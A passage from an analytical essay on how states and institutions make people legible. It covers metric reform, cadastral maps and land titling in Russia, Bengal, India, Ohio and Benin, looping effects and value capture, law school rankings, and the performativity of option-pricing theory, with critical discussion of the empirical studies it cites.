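Written contracts were the first to adopt the new units, though the new figures sometimes still reflected land quality, as the old ones had. Philibert Savoie, a notary at Brignais, converted the local land unit, the bicherée, into an average of 12.95 ares (an are is 100 square metres), almost exactly the 12.93 given in a published conversion table. But his individual conversions ranged from 10 to 16 ares, and in one deed he used 12, 13 and 14 for a garden, a field and a meadow. Gutton thinks Savoie was adjusting for land quality in a figure that should have recorded only area. Rounding accounts for some of the variation, but hardly for three values in one deed.

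The effect on markets is harder to isolate. Standard units make it easier for strangers to trade over long distances, but Scott also lists the growth of trade among the causes of the metric system, and railways, schools and cities were also transforming the economy at the time of the final conversion. There is better evidence that officials' aims changed. A Cambridge dissertation, *Metric reform as a workshop of scientific and economic governance*, finds that during the 1790s the French state gave up its ambition to manage production and strengthened its power to monitor the results.

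Equal citizenship was more a cause of uniform measures than an effect. Scott points out that as long as nobles and commoners had different legal rights, they could also have different rights over measures. The new units did change what ordinary people could do, because so many had to learn to convert. In 1810 the president of the Paris Agricultural Society said that most people who could read and write knew no arithmetic beyond addition and subtraction. Textbook writers used metric conversions to teach decimals and rounding, and Heilbron credits the metric system with making Europeans more numerate.

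Peasants had good reason to expect a fixed standard to protect them from their lords, since a lord cannot quietly enlarge a litre if anyone can compare his vessel with a public copy. But the Revolution had already removed much of the lords' power over measures by abolishing feudal rights before the metre existed. Any fixed unit, including the king's foot, could have provided most of the remaining protection. People still needed a fixed unit because rents in kind continued, and the end of the feudal system had caused more confusion and lawsuits over collecting them.

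In shops, the metric system at first gave sellers a new way to cheat. In a circular of March 1812, the minister complained that dishonest merchants were giving customers a fifth instead of a quarter, a tenth instead of an eighth and a twentieth instead of a sixteenth, a loss of 20 percent each time. He had a motive to exaggerate because he was defending a change of policy, but the trick would have been easy to play on anyone who did not understand decimals. Heilbron also cites an instruction in an arithmetic book of 1800 to round 0.741144 up to 0.75, which would have earned a shopkeeper a little extra on every small sale. A French merchant reportedly said that customers opposed the new units because they expected shopkeepers to gain, and shopkeepers opposed them because customers might work out the true cost.

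Ordinary people did not always want the standard either. *Popular Protest and the Persistence of Customary Corn Measures* is about resistance in the west of England to the Winchester bushel, the standard measure for grain. Whether a standard helps buyers depends partly on its size relative to the local unit and on whether sellers adjust the price.

Alder argues that the reform also changed how people valued work, by replacing an economy based on value with one in which everything had a price. Under the old system, a baker who feared a riot if he raised the customary price of bread could bake a smaller loaf instead. If the law fixed the weight of the loaf, he had to raise the price openly or absorb the cost of the flour.

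The day-of-work unit had also protected labourers. If a farmer pays 12 francs a hectare for ploughing, a labourer earns 4 francs a day on the loam field but only 2 on the stony one. Paid 3 francs a journal, he would earn 3 francs a day on either. The farmer could offer a higher rate per hectare for stony land, but they would then have to bargain over a difference that the old unit already accounted for.

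## Cadastral maps and fixed land tenure

Surveyors for a Dutch land tax of 1807, which followed the French model, all had to use the same units and draw their maps at a scale of 1:2,880. Uniform units let an official work out how much land a village contained, but he also needed to know whom to bill for each piece. A cadastral map can show this only if each piece has one person responsible for it. In much of the world, no one person was responsible because villagers held land under customary tenure, with rights that were set by local practice and often shared, seasonal or overlapping. Governments usually replaced customary tenure with freehold tenure, under which each parcel has one legal owner and the state records and enforces the owner's rights to use, sell and bequeath the land.

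Scott argued that officials changed landholding to fit their maps more than the reverse. His argument about reshaping is most likely to hold here, because a government that records someone as the owner of land can also evict everyone else from it.

### Rights that do not fit inside a boundary

Scott describes a hypothetical village, assembled from his own fieldwork and from reading about Southeast Asia. Each family may use certain plots during the main growing season and may plant only certain crops on them. Every seven years the village redistributes the plots according to each family's size and number of able-bodied adults. After the main harvest, the fields become common land, where anyone may glean, graze animals or plant a quick dry-season crop. A family owns the trees it planted, wherever they stand, but fallen fruit belongs to whoever picks it up. If a storm brings down a tree, the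 family keeps the trunk, the immediate neighbours take the branches and a poor villager may carry off the twigs and leaves. In a severe famine, the village stops feeding young wives who have no children yet and expects them to return to their home villages. Scott included that rule to warn readers against romanticizing custom.

A surveyor could draw the edges of every plot in this village, but he would struggle to fill in the column for the owner. For a single field, he might need to list one person for the growing season, with a note that that person's rights expire in four years, the whole village for the dry season, and a second person for the mango tree in the corner. The next village would need different columns. People also renegotiate their customs, so even a perfect record would only fix them as they stood on the day he made it.

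The large Norwegian farm, or *gard*, was also hard to map, because each household held a share of the farm's value, the *skyld*, and no particular part of its ground. Suppose one household held half the value and two others held a quarter each. A tax collector could divide a bill of 100 crowns into 50, 25 and 25, but a surveyor could not mark the first household's half on a map. The collector still had trouble deciding how large the bill should be, because people on these farms got much of their living from fishing, hunting, timber, resin and charcoal on common land, often shared with other villages, and officials had almost no way to monitor what they earned from it.

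Earlier governments had avoided most of this by taxing whole communities and letting them decide who paid. This gave local officials good reason to understate the cultivated area and exaggerate the damage after a storm. Reformers wanted to end this with a map and register of individual owners. They also claimed that common land was less productive than private land. Scott found their evidence unconvincing and thought they had shown only that common land produced less tax.

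In Napoleonic France, a deputy named Lalouette proposed fitting the law to local customs by collecting and classifying practices from the whole countryside and giving them legal force. But practices differed from one farm to the next, so somebody would have had to choose whose version became law, and local notables were best placed to get theirs chosen. Centralizers disliked the plan because they wanted a single national property law. An earlier draft code, which would have abolished most common grazing and rights of way, had also failed, because many revolutionaries feared that large landowners would use it to bring back feudal subordination. France never adopted a rural code of either kind.

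### How an entry in a register comes true

Suppose a government surveys one field in Scott's village and numbers it parcel 114. The clerk needs a single name, so he writes down that of the man who grew rice there that season. At this point the entry is false, or at best a small part of the truth.

The treasury now sends this man a bill every year, and he keeps the receipts. When the seven years are up, the village assigns the field to a larger family, and he refuses to leave. The dispute goes to a judge who has never seen the village and has no good way to assess what the neighbours tell him about custom. He can read the register and the receipts, so he rules for the man. If the neighbours take the field anyway, the police remove them. The man can now borrow against the field or sell it to somebody in town who has checked the register but has never heard of the gleaners. The buyer puts up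 a fence, and parcel 114 then has exactly one owner, as the clerk wrote.

The clerk's entry would have had little effect without the court and the police. A village that receives separate tax bills can still pool the money and keep redistributing its land. Redistribution stops when someone who would lose from it can call in outsiders to prevent it and thinks the land is worth a quarrel with the neighbours.

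People who understood the new papers could gain a lot of land. In the Mekong Delta, Vietnamese secretaries and interpreters were intermediaries between French officials and the villagers. Some of them became landlords of entire villages by attending to the deeds and fees, while the inhabitants believed they had cleared common land that was free for the taking.

Scott distinguishes "facts on paper" from "facts on the ground". The owner listed at the land office may not control the land, and Scott thinks some unofficial system of tenure always survives alongside the official one. He also cites a Swedish study which found that surveyors straightened irregular boundaries on their maps to save themselves work.

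Many countries had no cadastral map until late, because powerful people opposed it. The nobility and clergy, who had taxing powers and exemptions to protect, blocked Colbert's plan for a national survey of France in 1679. English lawyers, who earned their living from the existing confusion, delayed a survey for much longer. Governments met less opposition in places they had conquered. English officials, for example, surveyed Ireland thoroughly after Cromwell's conquest.

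Even a complete register is weak evidence that villagers hold land differently from before. They may also change their practices without doing what the register implies, and a village that comes to match its register may be richer or poorer as a result. These outcomes were unusually distinct in Russia before the First World War, because a peasant could acquire a title without changing the layout of his fields.

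### Strips, titles and farmsteads in Russia

After the emancipation of the serfs in 1861, more than two-thirds of the arable land in European Russia belonged to village communes. A commune divided its fields into long, narrow strips and gave each household some in every part of the village. In the villages Scott describes, a household might have ten or fifteen strips.

Scattering a family's strips of land worked as insurance. Suppose a strip of low ground yields 4 sacks of grain in a wet year and 10 in a dry one, and a strip of high ground does the reverse. A family with ten low strips harvests 40 sacks in a wet year and 100 in a dry year. A family with five strips of each kind harvests 70 sacks every year. Over an equal number of wet and dry years, both families average 70 sacks, but if a family needs 60 sacks a year to live, the first goes hungry in every wet year and the second never does.

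The pattern of strips bewildered outsiders, but the villagers managed it with simple methods. They could adjust the strips by moving stakes along one side of a field, and they divided irregular fields by expected yield instead of area. From time to time, many communes redistributed the strips as families grew and shrank. Castañeda Dower and Markevich (2017) report in *The Stolypin Reform and Agricultural Productivity in Late Imperial Russia* that about 80 percent of communes had the power to do this, but that almost 40 percent of those had not used it since emancipation.

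The system had drawbacks. Some strips were only half a metre wide, much too narrow for a machine, and families sometimes left the most distant ones uncultivated. Because the whole village grazed its animals on the stubble, everyone had to follow the same farming calendar, and a household that wanted to try a new crop had to persuade its neighbours first.

Officials wanted to replace the strips with compact private farms, which they took to be the western European model. A decree of 9 November 1906 began the reform named after the prime minister, Petr Stolypin. It allowed a household to leave the commune and take individual title to the strips it was using. The household could also ask the authorities to exchange its strips for one block of land, and two-thirds of the commune could vote to consolidate everyone's land at once. Households that expected to lose land at the next redistribution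 had the strongest reason to take a title, because they could keep their extra land free or at less than the market price. The titles fixed a distribution of land that the commune had expected to revise.

In the village of Novoselok, where people lived off crops, grazing and timber, surveyors laid out seventeen separate farmsteads and tried to give each some meadow, arable land and forest. In Khotynitsa, which had crops and a little grazing, they created ten farmsteads and 78 compact farms whose owners still lived in the village centre. An official could now find every farm on a map and its owner in a list.

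Scott prints maps of both villages from before and after the reform but warns that they are misleading. Surveyors came close to the neat rectangles they had drawn only on newly settled land. Elsewhere, peasants generally thwarted their plans. Some villages made "paper consolidations", in which the new farmers went on working their old strips. In others, peasants consolidated land without authorization, so the records may have understated the change.

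By 1915, about two million (16 percent) of the 12.3 million peasant households in European Russia had taken title, and about 1.2 million (10 percent) had consolidated their land. Historians disagree about whether the officials were slow or the peasants unwilling. More than six million households had applied to consolidate, so a lack of interest cannot be the whole explanation, though that figure may include families forced to join by a two-thirds vote. The government certainly had too few surveyors. It had 600 land engineers in 1906 and 3,300 in 1914, along with some 7,000 assistants, and a consolidation could take two years.

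Communes were also often hostile to households that tried to leave. Only a quarter of those that left agreed on terms with their commune, and about 250,000 households withdrew their applications, presumably under pressure. Communes illegally kept people with consolidated plots out of the shared pasture and forest, or let livestock loose on their new fields.

For Scott, the best evidence that the countryside had not become legible comes from the government's requisitions of grain and draft animals during the First World War. Officials had no idea what a reasonable demand would be, so they ruined some farmers while others successfully hoarded. This evidence is rather indirect, because even a perfect register of owners would not have recorded how much grain was in a barn, and nine households in ten had never consolidated their land.

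Castañeda Dower and Markevich tried to measure the reform's effect on harvests, using grain yields per hectare of peasant land in 45 provinces between 1905 and 1914. A simple comparison of provinces would be misleading, because peasants chose whether to take part, and those who did may have differed from the rest in ways that also affected yields. The researchers therefore used bureaucratic delays. For each province and period, they calculated the share of pending title applications that officials approved and the number of consolidations that surveyors completed per new request. If those rates depended on the supply of clerks and surveyors and were unrelated to farming, differences in the speed of the reform worked somewhat like an experiment.

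Castañeda Dower and Markevich used this method and found that titles alone lowered yields. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of households taking title reduced the harvest by 52 kilograms per hectare, against an average of about 770. An equivalent increase in consolidations by whole villages raised it by about 180 kilograms, or 24 percent. Consolidation by single households had no clear effect. Both kinds of consolidation spared farmers the walk between distant strips, so the researchers concluded that the gain came from farmers no longer having to coordinate with everyone else who held strips in the village. Deliveries of farm machinery also rose in the year after villages consolidated.

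On these estimates, peasants produced less grain after gaining title to their scattered strips. The researchers suspect that the paperwork used up time and money, but they can't rule out that families with titles put less work into the land. Some may have had good reason to, since a family that sold its strips and moved to a town or to Siberia might have been much better off even if the land then yielded less.

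The total effect is less certain than these figures suggest. In their 2017 abstract, Castañeda Dower and Markevich calculate that a complete reform would have doubled grain production. In their introduction, they write that the reform as carried out more than doubled yields. This cannot be right, since by their own figures average yields rose only roughly 36 percent, from about 700 kilograms per hectare in 1905 to almost 950 in 1913. In a simpler calculation in the same paper, they attribute a 33 percent increase to the reform. That would leave almost nothing for any other cause, yet they cite Kopsidis, Bruisch and Bromley, who found that yields on peasant allotments and on private land followed similar paths from 1892 to 1913. In the abstract of the journal version, *The Stolypin reform and agricultural productivity in late imperial Russia* (2019), they claim only that the overall effect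 was positive.

The method also has a weakness. Disputes over land within a village would have delayed the surveyor and might have reduced the harvest. If so, the speed of consolidation partly measured how well the villagers got on.

Still, other research also points to the commune as having reduced output. Markevich and Zhuravskaya separated the two parts of the abolition of serfdom and found that freeing the serfs raised agricultural productivity considerably, while the accompanying land reform lowered it, apparently by strengthening the communes that redistributed land. But neither study measured whether the strips protected families from hunger in bad years. In the example of the wet and dry years, the family with ten low strips and the family with a mixture have the same average harvest, but only the first goes hungry. A province's average yield over ten years would not show that difference.

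### Who became an owner in Bengal

Russian peasants were mostly choosing whether to become owners of land they already farmed. In Bengal, the British gave ownership to somebody else.

The East India Company gained the right to collect land revenue in Bengal and Bihar in 1765. Much of this revenue passed through zamindars, local magnates who collected tax, kept order and settled disputes. Under the Permanent Settlement of 1793, the Company declared the zamindars to be proprietors of the land and fixed their payments to the government forever. *History, Institutions, and Economic Performance* (Banerjee and Iyer, 2005) explains that a landlord could set the terms for the peasants under him, dispossess those who did not pay, and keep whatever was left after paying the Company. He could also sell his position or leave it to his heirs. The people who worked the land became tenants whom he could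 remove at will.

Scott writes that the settlement created a new class of owners with rights that had not existed before, and that millions of cultivators, tenants and labourers lost customary rights to the land and what it produced. Historians have disputed how new the class was. Banerjee and Iyer quote Tapan Ray Chaudhuri, who saw clear continuity in the zamindars' rights and obligations before and after 1793. They also cite scholars who think the British mistook local chieftains for large farmers. Both views may be partly right, because a family could keep collecting from the same villages while the law turned its claim on their taxes into ownership of their fields. The cultivators' loss of protection is easier to establish. Tenancy laws came only decades later, with the Bengal Rent Act of 1859 and a fuller Tenancy Act in 1885.

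The Company did all this without a cadastral map. Iversen, Palmer-Jones and Sen (2012), in *On The Colonial Origins of Agricultural Development in India*, list the absence of a survey as one of the settlement's distinguishing features, and date the first cadastral surveys in these areas to the late nineteenth century. For about a century, the government knew what each landlord owed but very little about who farmed which field. Bengal therefore supports Scott's claim that a fiscal shorthand can change who owns the land, but it is also evidence against giving maps too much of the credit, because a list of taxpayers was enough when the government would enforce it.

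The British used different systems elsewhere in India. In most of Madras and Bombay, officials surveyed the fields and made each cultivator, or *raiyat*, directly responsible for his own tax. His entry in a record of rights served as his title. In the North-West Provinces and Punjab, officials dealt with groups that owned a village jointly, though in some places the group was a single family.

These choices often had little to do with local conditions. In Madras, Sir Thomas Munro argued for settling the land revenue with individual cultivators. He said this would raise productivity, protect peasants from extortion, insure them against bad years and secure the revenue, and that it was the ancient custom of the south. The Madras Board of Revenue argued for settling with landlords on almost exactly the same grounds, including ancient custom. Munro went to London and won over the Company's directors,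 who ordered his system for the whole province after 1820.

### Landlord and cultivator districts after independence

India abolished the landlords' formal position in the early 1950s, and independent India has had no direct tax on farm incomes. Banerjee and Iyer asked whether the old land revenue systems still affected farming. They took 166 districts where the British had set up the land revenue system, estimated how much of each had been outside landlord control in the 1870s or 1880s, and compared farming in those districts from 1956 to 1987. They adjusted for rainfall, soil, altitude, latitude, coastal location and the date of British conquest.

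Districts wholly outside landlord control irrigated a larger share of their cropped area than districts wholly under landlords, and the difference was 24 percent of the average for all districts. The difference in fertilizer use was 43 percent of the average. Yields in the districts outside landlord control were about 16 percent higher overall and 23 percent higher for wheat. Yet the landlord districts had more rain and deeper soil, and they had higher yields in the few colonial records. The gap widened after 1965, when new seeds and public investment were transforming Indian farming. Banerjee and Iyer suggest that a history of antagonism between landlords and peasants left people in the landlord districts less able to act together and claim their share of public spending.

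They checked whether the British might have put landlords in places that would have done badly anyway. Among 35 districts that bordered a district with the other system, the gap in overall yields was still about 15 percent. They also used the timing of conquest. Districts that came under British revenue control between 1820 and 1856 mostly were not given landlords, because Munro and his allies had won the argument by then. After the revolt of 1857, the British again wanted landlords on their side. Estimates based on this timing were larger than the simple ones, though less precise.

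Iversen and colleagues disputed Banerjee and Iyer's classification of nearly all of the Central Provinces of India as landlord territory. In the 1860s the British gave proprietary rights there to *malguzars*, who were mainly village headmen. But surveyors also measured every field, and officials gave many cultivators rights that the headmen could not take away. Some tenants had hereditary rights and a rent fixed for the term of the settlement, and others paid the headman no rent. Using the original settlement reports and gazetteers, Iversen and colleagues calculated that the share of land under such protection ranged from about 10 percent in Mandla to 63 percent in Betul, excluding two districts that were wholly non-landlord.

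The table gives Iversen and colleagues' estimates of the advantage of a wholly non-landlord district under three ways of treating the Central Provinces. Yields are in hundredths of a logarithm, which are roughly percentages. Standard errors are in brackets, and an estimate much smaller than twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

| Non-landlord advantage | Original classification | Central Provinces as mixed | Central Provinces left out |
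|---|---|---|---|
| Irrigated share of cropped area (percentage points) | 6.5 (3.4) | 2.7 (4.1) | −2.5 (4.7) |
| Fertilizer (kg per hectare) | 10.7 (3.3) | 8.3 (4.1) | 3.4 (4.7) |
| Yield of 15 main crops | 15.7 (7.1) | 8.6 (7.7) | −3.4 (7.8) |
| Rice yield | 17.1 (8.1) | 11.4 (8.8) | −1.7 (9.1) |
| Wheat yield | 22.9 (6.8) | 18.6 (7.7) | 5.2 (7.7) |

Iversen and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence that landlord systems harmed later farming. Their own preferred classification does not quite support that. Every estimate stays positive and some are not much smaller, so the original finding is weakened but not overturned. Leaving the region out does more damage to that finding, because the result does not depend on how a *malguzar* is classified. Without the region's 21 districts, out of 166, the advantage in overall yields disappears. The remaining evidence is imprecise, and is consistent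 with anything from a disadvantage of about 17 percent to an advantage of about 13 percent. But a general effect of landlords across India should not depend so heavily on one region, which might have farmed less productively for other reasons.

Iversen and colleagues published their criticism in the *Journal of Development Studies* as *On the Colonial Origins of Agricultural Development in India* (2013), and Banerjee and Iyer answered in the same issue with a four-page *Response to "A re-examination of Banerjee and Iyer"* (2013). Iyer and Weir (2024), in *The Colonial Legacy in India*, kept the original classification and extended the data to 2011. By then, the gap in irrigation between landlord and non-landlord districts had closed and the gaps in the use of new rice and wheat varieties had narrowed, but the gap in fertilizer use had more than doubled. Yields were still about 20 percent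 higher in non-landlord districts between 1988 and 2011. These findings about how the difference changed over time depend on the original classification being right, so they cannot settle the disagreement about it.

Two other studies support a lasting disadvantage for landlord areas. Ratnoo (2024), in *Persistent effects of colonial land tenure institutions*, compared villages instead of districts and found that those once assigned to landlords had more poverty and lower consumption in 2012. *British Colonial Institutions and Economic Development in India* reports that non-landlord regions were already doing better before independence, which conflicts with Banerjee and Iyer's view that they pulled ahead only in the 1960s.

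None of this research compares official tenure with customary tenure, because the British had imposed a revenue system on every district studied. The cultivator districts were more legible than the landlord districts, since officials had surveyed the fields and named a holder for each. If the landlord effect is real, peasants did worse where the government recorded less about them and gave the land to the man who paid the tax. That would mean the harm in Bengal came more from whom officials chose as the owner than from their recording one.

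### The case for fixed boundaries

Thomas Jefferson wanted to divide the American land west of the Ohio River into ten-mile squares. He thought irregular plots encouraged fraud, and cited Massachusetts, where holdings were between 10 and 100 percent larger than the deeds allowed. Congress instead adopted townships six miles square. A clerk who had never seen the land could register a square of it, and a buyer could find it from its number. A similar grid in New Zealand inspired a satirical poem about roads that ran straight over cliffs and gullies.

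Ohio is an unusually good place to test the benefits of a survey grid. Virginia had reserved a large district there for its veterans of the Revolutionary War, who chose their own plots and described the boundaries by trees, streams and stones. Surveyors divided the surrounding land into rectangular plots. In *The Demarcation of Land and the Role of Coordinating Property Institutions* (2011), the economists Gary Libecap and Dean Lueck found that land in the grid was worth considerably more in the nineteenth century, and that a difference persisted into the twenty-first. Regular plots fit together without gaps or overlaps, which leaves less for neighbours to dispute and buyers to investigate.

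Both groups of settlers in Ohio had freehold, so the comparison is about how best to mark out private land, not whether land should be private. Land prices also measure what the plots were worth to the people who could buy them. Scott points out that surveyors in settler colonies met little resistance largely because they ignored the indigenous people who already held the land in common.

An experiment in Benin comes closer to Scott's imaginary village. The government there used public lotteries to choose villages for a programme to record customary land rights. Surveyors and villagers walked the boundaries together, agreed on who held each parcel and set cornerstones to mark it. *Formalization without certification?* (Goldstein, Houngbedji, Kondylis and colleagues, 2018) compared the chosen villages with those that had lost the lottery. Because the choice was random, earlier differences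 between the two groups were not the concern they were in Russia or India.

The study took place before most households had received any certificate of ownership, so it measured the effect of the mapping and the cornerstones. Farmers in the chosen villages invested more in trees and perennial crops, which pay off only if they expect to keep the land for years, but their harvests had not yet improved. Women left more of their land in these villages fallow, which helps the soil recover, and moved some of their farming to plots outside the village, apparently to guard those plots, which had no cornerstones.

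## How people come to fit a category, and how they game it instead

Farmers in Benin planted more trees once cornerstones marked their land. Filipinos took surnames from a catalogue because officials rejected papers without them, and some Russian peasants took title to their strips to avoid losing land at the next redistribution. Scott's idea of reshaping covers all these people, but they changed for different reasons, and the reason affects how long a change lasts. Someone who uses an official name only in court will probably drop it if the court stops requiring it, while someone who has come to think of the name as her own will keep it.

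The historical cases involve at least five mechanisms: enforcement, incentive, removal, shared convenience and changed self-understanding. Several usually operate at once, but each leaves different evidence.

Enforcement means that an authority recognizes only the recorded version, as Spanish officials did with Filipinos' names. A historian can find out how much enforcement contributes by looking at what people do where officials cannot see them, or after officials stop checking. French artisans who used metres only in their contracts evidently did so because the law required it.

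An incentive leaves people free to choose but makes one choice more rewarding. More people should respond when the reward grows, and their behaviour should change at whatever threshold the rules set. If a government starts taxing houses at eight windows instead of ten, householders who only want to save money will brick up more windows.

Removing some members of a population can make it fit a category better, even if the remaining members stay the same. German foresters got uniform forests by clearing mixed woodland and planting rows of spruce. Similarly, suppose a law school's applicants have test scores of 150, 155, 160, 165 and 170. If it admits them all, its median is 160, and if it rejects the two lowest, its median is 165, though nobody has learned anything. A researcher who wants to know whether people changed or were only selected has to follow the same individuals over time, because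 an average can rise either way.

Sometimes people adopt a standard because everyone gains from having one. Swedish voters overwhelmingly rejected driving on the right in a 1955 referendum, but the government switched to it in 1967. The morning after the switch, a driver would have kept right even with no police on the road. People who conform for shared convenience don't much mind which standard they use and will change if everybody else does.

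The gains are not always shared equally. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) cites Jack Schneider and Ethan Hutt's history of American school grades. Standard grades made it easier for students to move between schools, but the demand for them came largely from administrators and employers. A student might have learned more from written comments.

The hardest mechanism to establish is a change in how people understand themselves, as happened to the people in Batavia whom Dutch officials had classified as Chinese. The best evidence for such a change is people keeping to the category when nobody checks or rewards them, especially when doing so puts them at a disadvantage.

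### Looping effects and value capture

The Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking studied how people respond to being classified, notably in *Making Up People* (1986) and *The Looping Effects of Human Kinds* (1995). When experts describe a kind of person, the people described, along with their families and doctors, learn of the description and begin to act differently. The experts then revise their outdated description, and people respond to the new version. Hacking called this a looping effect. He contrasted people with quarks, which are the same whatever physicists call them.

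Hacking's best-known example is multiple personality. A few American psychiatrists began diagnosing it around 1970, and at first a typical patient had two or three personalities. By his account, the average had reached 17 within about a decade. Psychiatrists had come to expect more personalities, therapists looked for them, and patients produced them.

An increase in diagnoses of multiple personality does not prove that patients changed, because doctors may have started to notice a condition they used to miss. The growing number of personalities per patient is harder to explain that way. But therapists could have drawn out the extra personalities in patients who knew nothing about the diagnosis. Classification often affects people through how others treat them. A child in a class for slow learners may fall behind because the lessons are too easy, whether or not she knows what kind of class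 it is.

Muhammad Ali Khalidi made a related objection in *Interactive Kinds* (2010), arguing that such loops also occur outside the human world. When breeders classify dogs and mate them accordingly, the breed changes even though the dogs don't know what breed they are. It changes because breeders keep some dogs from reproducing. Hacking's loops therefore need separate evidence that people's awareness of the category made a difference.

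Nguyen, a philosopher at the University of Utah, writes about scores and rankings. He uses "value capture" to describe what happens when a person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming, but their surroundings present a simplified version, usually as a number, and that version comes to dominate their reasoning unmodified. He describes a couple on holiday in Europe who refused to go to the opera with friends because it would not add enough steps to their Fitbits.

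People can use a number without being captured by it. Someone who counts steps but stops every few months to ask whether she feels healthier still controls how she uses the number. In a less obvious kind of capture, an academic still says she cares about truth but judges each of her articles by its citation count.

Nguyen objects to value capture because he thinks people live better by values they have adjusted to their own experience. He was miserable when he pursued ever harder climbing grades, and happy once he looked for elegant climbs instead. An institution cannot let each person adjust its measure this way, because it has to mean the same thing in every office. He therefore doubts that better metrics would solve the problem.

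Nguyen accepts that people buy Fitbits because they want the motivation, but he replies that a badly fitting value can do harm even if someone chose it freely. He also agrees that a shared target is worth the drawbacks for some purposes, such as vaccination. His argument is weaker on evidence, since he relies heavily on his own life to show that adjusted values make people happier. Also, if a person's values were still forming, there may be no earlier standard for judging whether she lost anything.

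In *The Score: How to Stop Playing Somebody Else's Game* (2026), he argues that keeping score encourages creativity in games but leads to rigid policies and distorted values in institutions, according to the Publishers Weekly review. His trouble with climbing grades doesn't fit this contrast well, because climbing is a pastime he could have given up at any time. Being free to change the goal may matter more than whether the activity is a game.

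The book opens with its author's capture by the rankings of philosophy departments and journals. 99% Invisible's *The Score* recounts that nobody told him to care about the rankings, but he came to assume that success meant climbing them. He grew so bored with his work that he nearly left philosophy after ten years. Then he gave up the metrics and followed his curiosity, though this seemed likely to ruin his career. If dropping the rankings was that risky, he also had an ordinary incentive to follow them.

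Nguyen takes a better example from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry. The United Nations published its Human Development Index, which ranks countries, with a long report warning that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and became intensely concerned with their rank, even though a higher rank offered prestige rather than money or any other concrete reward.

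### Law school rankings

The magazine *U.S. News & World Report* ranks American law schools every year. In *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder examined how the schools responded. They interviewed well over a hundred administrators and teachers and studied how prospective students used the rankings. They call it "reactivity" when people change their behaviour because someone is measuring it.

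Law school rankings changed the schools they measured, partly through self-fulfilling prophecy. Surveys of academics, lawyers and judges made up 40 percent of a school's score. Few respondents knew much about most of the schools, so they tended to go by general reputation, which earlier rankings had helped to form. Applicants also paid close attention to small differences in rank. A school that fell a few places for no important reason could lose strong applicants and end up with a class that really was weaker.

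The other was commensuration, which means putting different things on a single scale. Before the rankings, one school might train corporate lawyers and another might serve a poor local community. A single list placed the second school lower, because the rank counted applicants' test scores and grades but not work for the community. In their later book *Engines of Anxiety*, which Nguyen discusses, Espeland and Sauder report that most schools with distinctive missions abandoned those missions.

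Schools conformed in some respects and gamed the rankings in others. They moved scholarship money from students who needed it to applicants with high test scores, which did change who attended. Some also moved students with low scores into part-time programmes, which *U.S. News* did not count, or encouraged applications from people they would reject, to look more selective. Some gave their own unemployed graduates temporary jobs in time for the employment survey. *U.S. News* and the American Bar Association later tightened the rules, so that a job in a beauty salon no longer counted the same as one in a law firm. According to GSRA's *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), Sauder called the process "a continual game" in which schools found a way around each improvement.

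The interviews are good evidence of how schools manipulated the figures, since administrators had little reason to invent stories that embarrassed them. They are weaker evidence of how much the rankings changed legal education overall. The magazine ranked law schools throughout the country, so researchers had no similar group of unranked schools to compare them with, and a dean who disliked a change could blame the rankings for it.

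Nguyen thinks most administrators were responding to incentives, while many students had come to value rank for its own sake. Espeland and Sauder found that a majority of students seemed to care about rank directly. But employers read the same rankings, so a student who only wanted a good job would often have chosen the same school. A clearer sign of capture would be a student who turned down a cheaper and more suitable school for one ranked two places higher, even though no employer cared about the difference.

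### The option formula

A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price, up to or on a given date. In 1973 Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton published a theory of what such an option should cost, and in the same year the Chicago Board Options Exchange opened. For an option that the holder can use only on the final date, on a share that pays no dividend, the formula is:

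C = S·N(d₁) − K·e^(−rT)·N(d₂)

Here d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T. C is the price of the option, S the share price, K the fixed price, T the time left in years, r the interest rate and σ the volatility, a measure of how much the share price moves. N(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x.

Suppose the share price and the option's fixed price are both $100, the option has three months left and the interest rate is zero. The option should cost $3.99 if volatility is 20 percent a year, and $5.98 if it is 30 percent. Suppose a trader expects 20 percent and sees the option priced at $5.98. He can sell it and buy about half a share to protect himself, adjusting his holding as the share price moves. If his estimate is right and trading is cheap, he makes about $2 whether the share rises or falls. When enough traders do this, their selling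 pushes the option's price towards $3.99.

The sociologists MacKenzie and Millo (2003) argued in *Constructing a market, performing theory* that the Black-Scholes theory of option pricing succeeded partly because people used it. In the first months of the Chicago Board Options Exchange, market prices commonly differed from the formula's prices by 30 to 40 percent. By 1976–78, the typical gap was around 2 percent. Traders carried sheets of prices that Fischer Black had calculated and sold to them. Meanwhile, the market became more like the one in the theory, which assumed that people could trade without cost and borrow freely. Commissions fell, for example, after American regulators abolished fixed rates in 1975. The theory also made options look less like gambling, which helped the exchange win acceptance.

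Performativity is the causal influence of a description on the thing it describes. The option formula is an unusually good case because researchers could measure the fit repeatedly. But the fit could also have become closer because the formula was correct and traders moved towards it as they learned to price options properly.

The stock market crash of October 1987 counts against both simple explanations. On 19 October, the Dow Jones average fell 22.6 percent and futures on the Standard and Poor's 500 index fell 29 percent (MacKenzie, 2006, *An Engine, Not a Camera*). The formula assumes that prices move smoothly and that their proportional changes follow a bell curve. With a volatility of 20 percent a year, a typical daily movement is about 1.3 percent (20 divided by the square root of 252 trading days). Under these assumptions, the fall in the futures was about 27 standard deviations, which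 should not happen even once in the lifetime of the universe.

According to the formula, all options on one index with the same final date should imply the same volatility, whatever their fixed price. Prices came close to this before the crash, but afterwards options that protected their holders against a large fall were persistently more expensive than the formula predicted, presumably because traders now feared another crash.

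The use of option theory may have made the crash worse. Portfolio insurers, whose strategy was based on the theory, sold futures as prices fell, which added to the fall, though how much is disputed. In *Counterperformativity*, MacKenzie and Bamford apply the title term to cases in which using a model undermines its assumptions.

Scott Mixon's *Option Markets and Implied Volatility* (2009) compares modern option prices with those from the nineteenth century, before the theory existed. He found that traders in both periods priced options in much the same pattern, including higher prices for protection against a fall. Modern models and exchanges had brought prices much closer to the formula but had not fundamentally changed how traders behaved. This supports a limited version of MacKenzie and Millo's claim, in which the formula changed the level of prices and may have suppressed, for a decade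 or so, an older pattern that returned after the crash.

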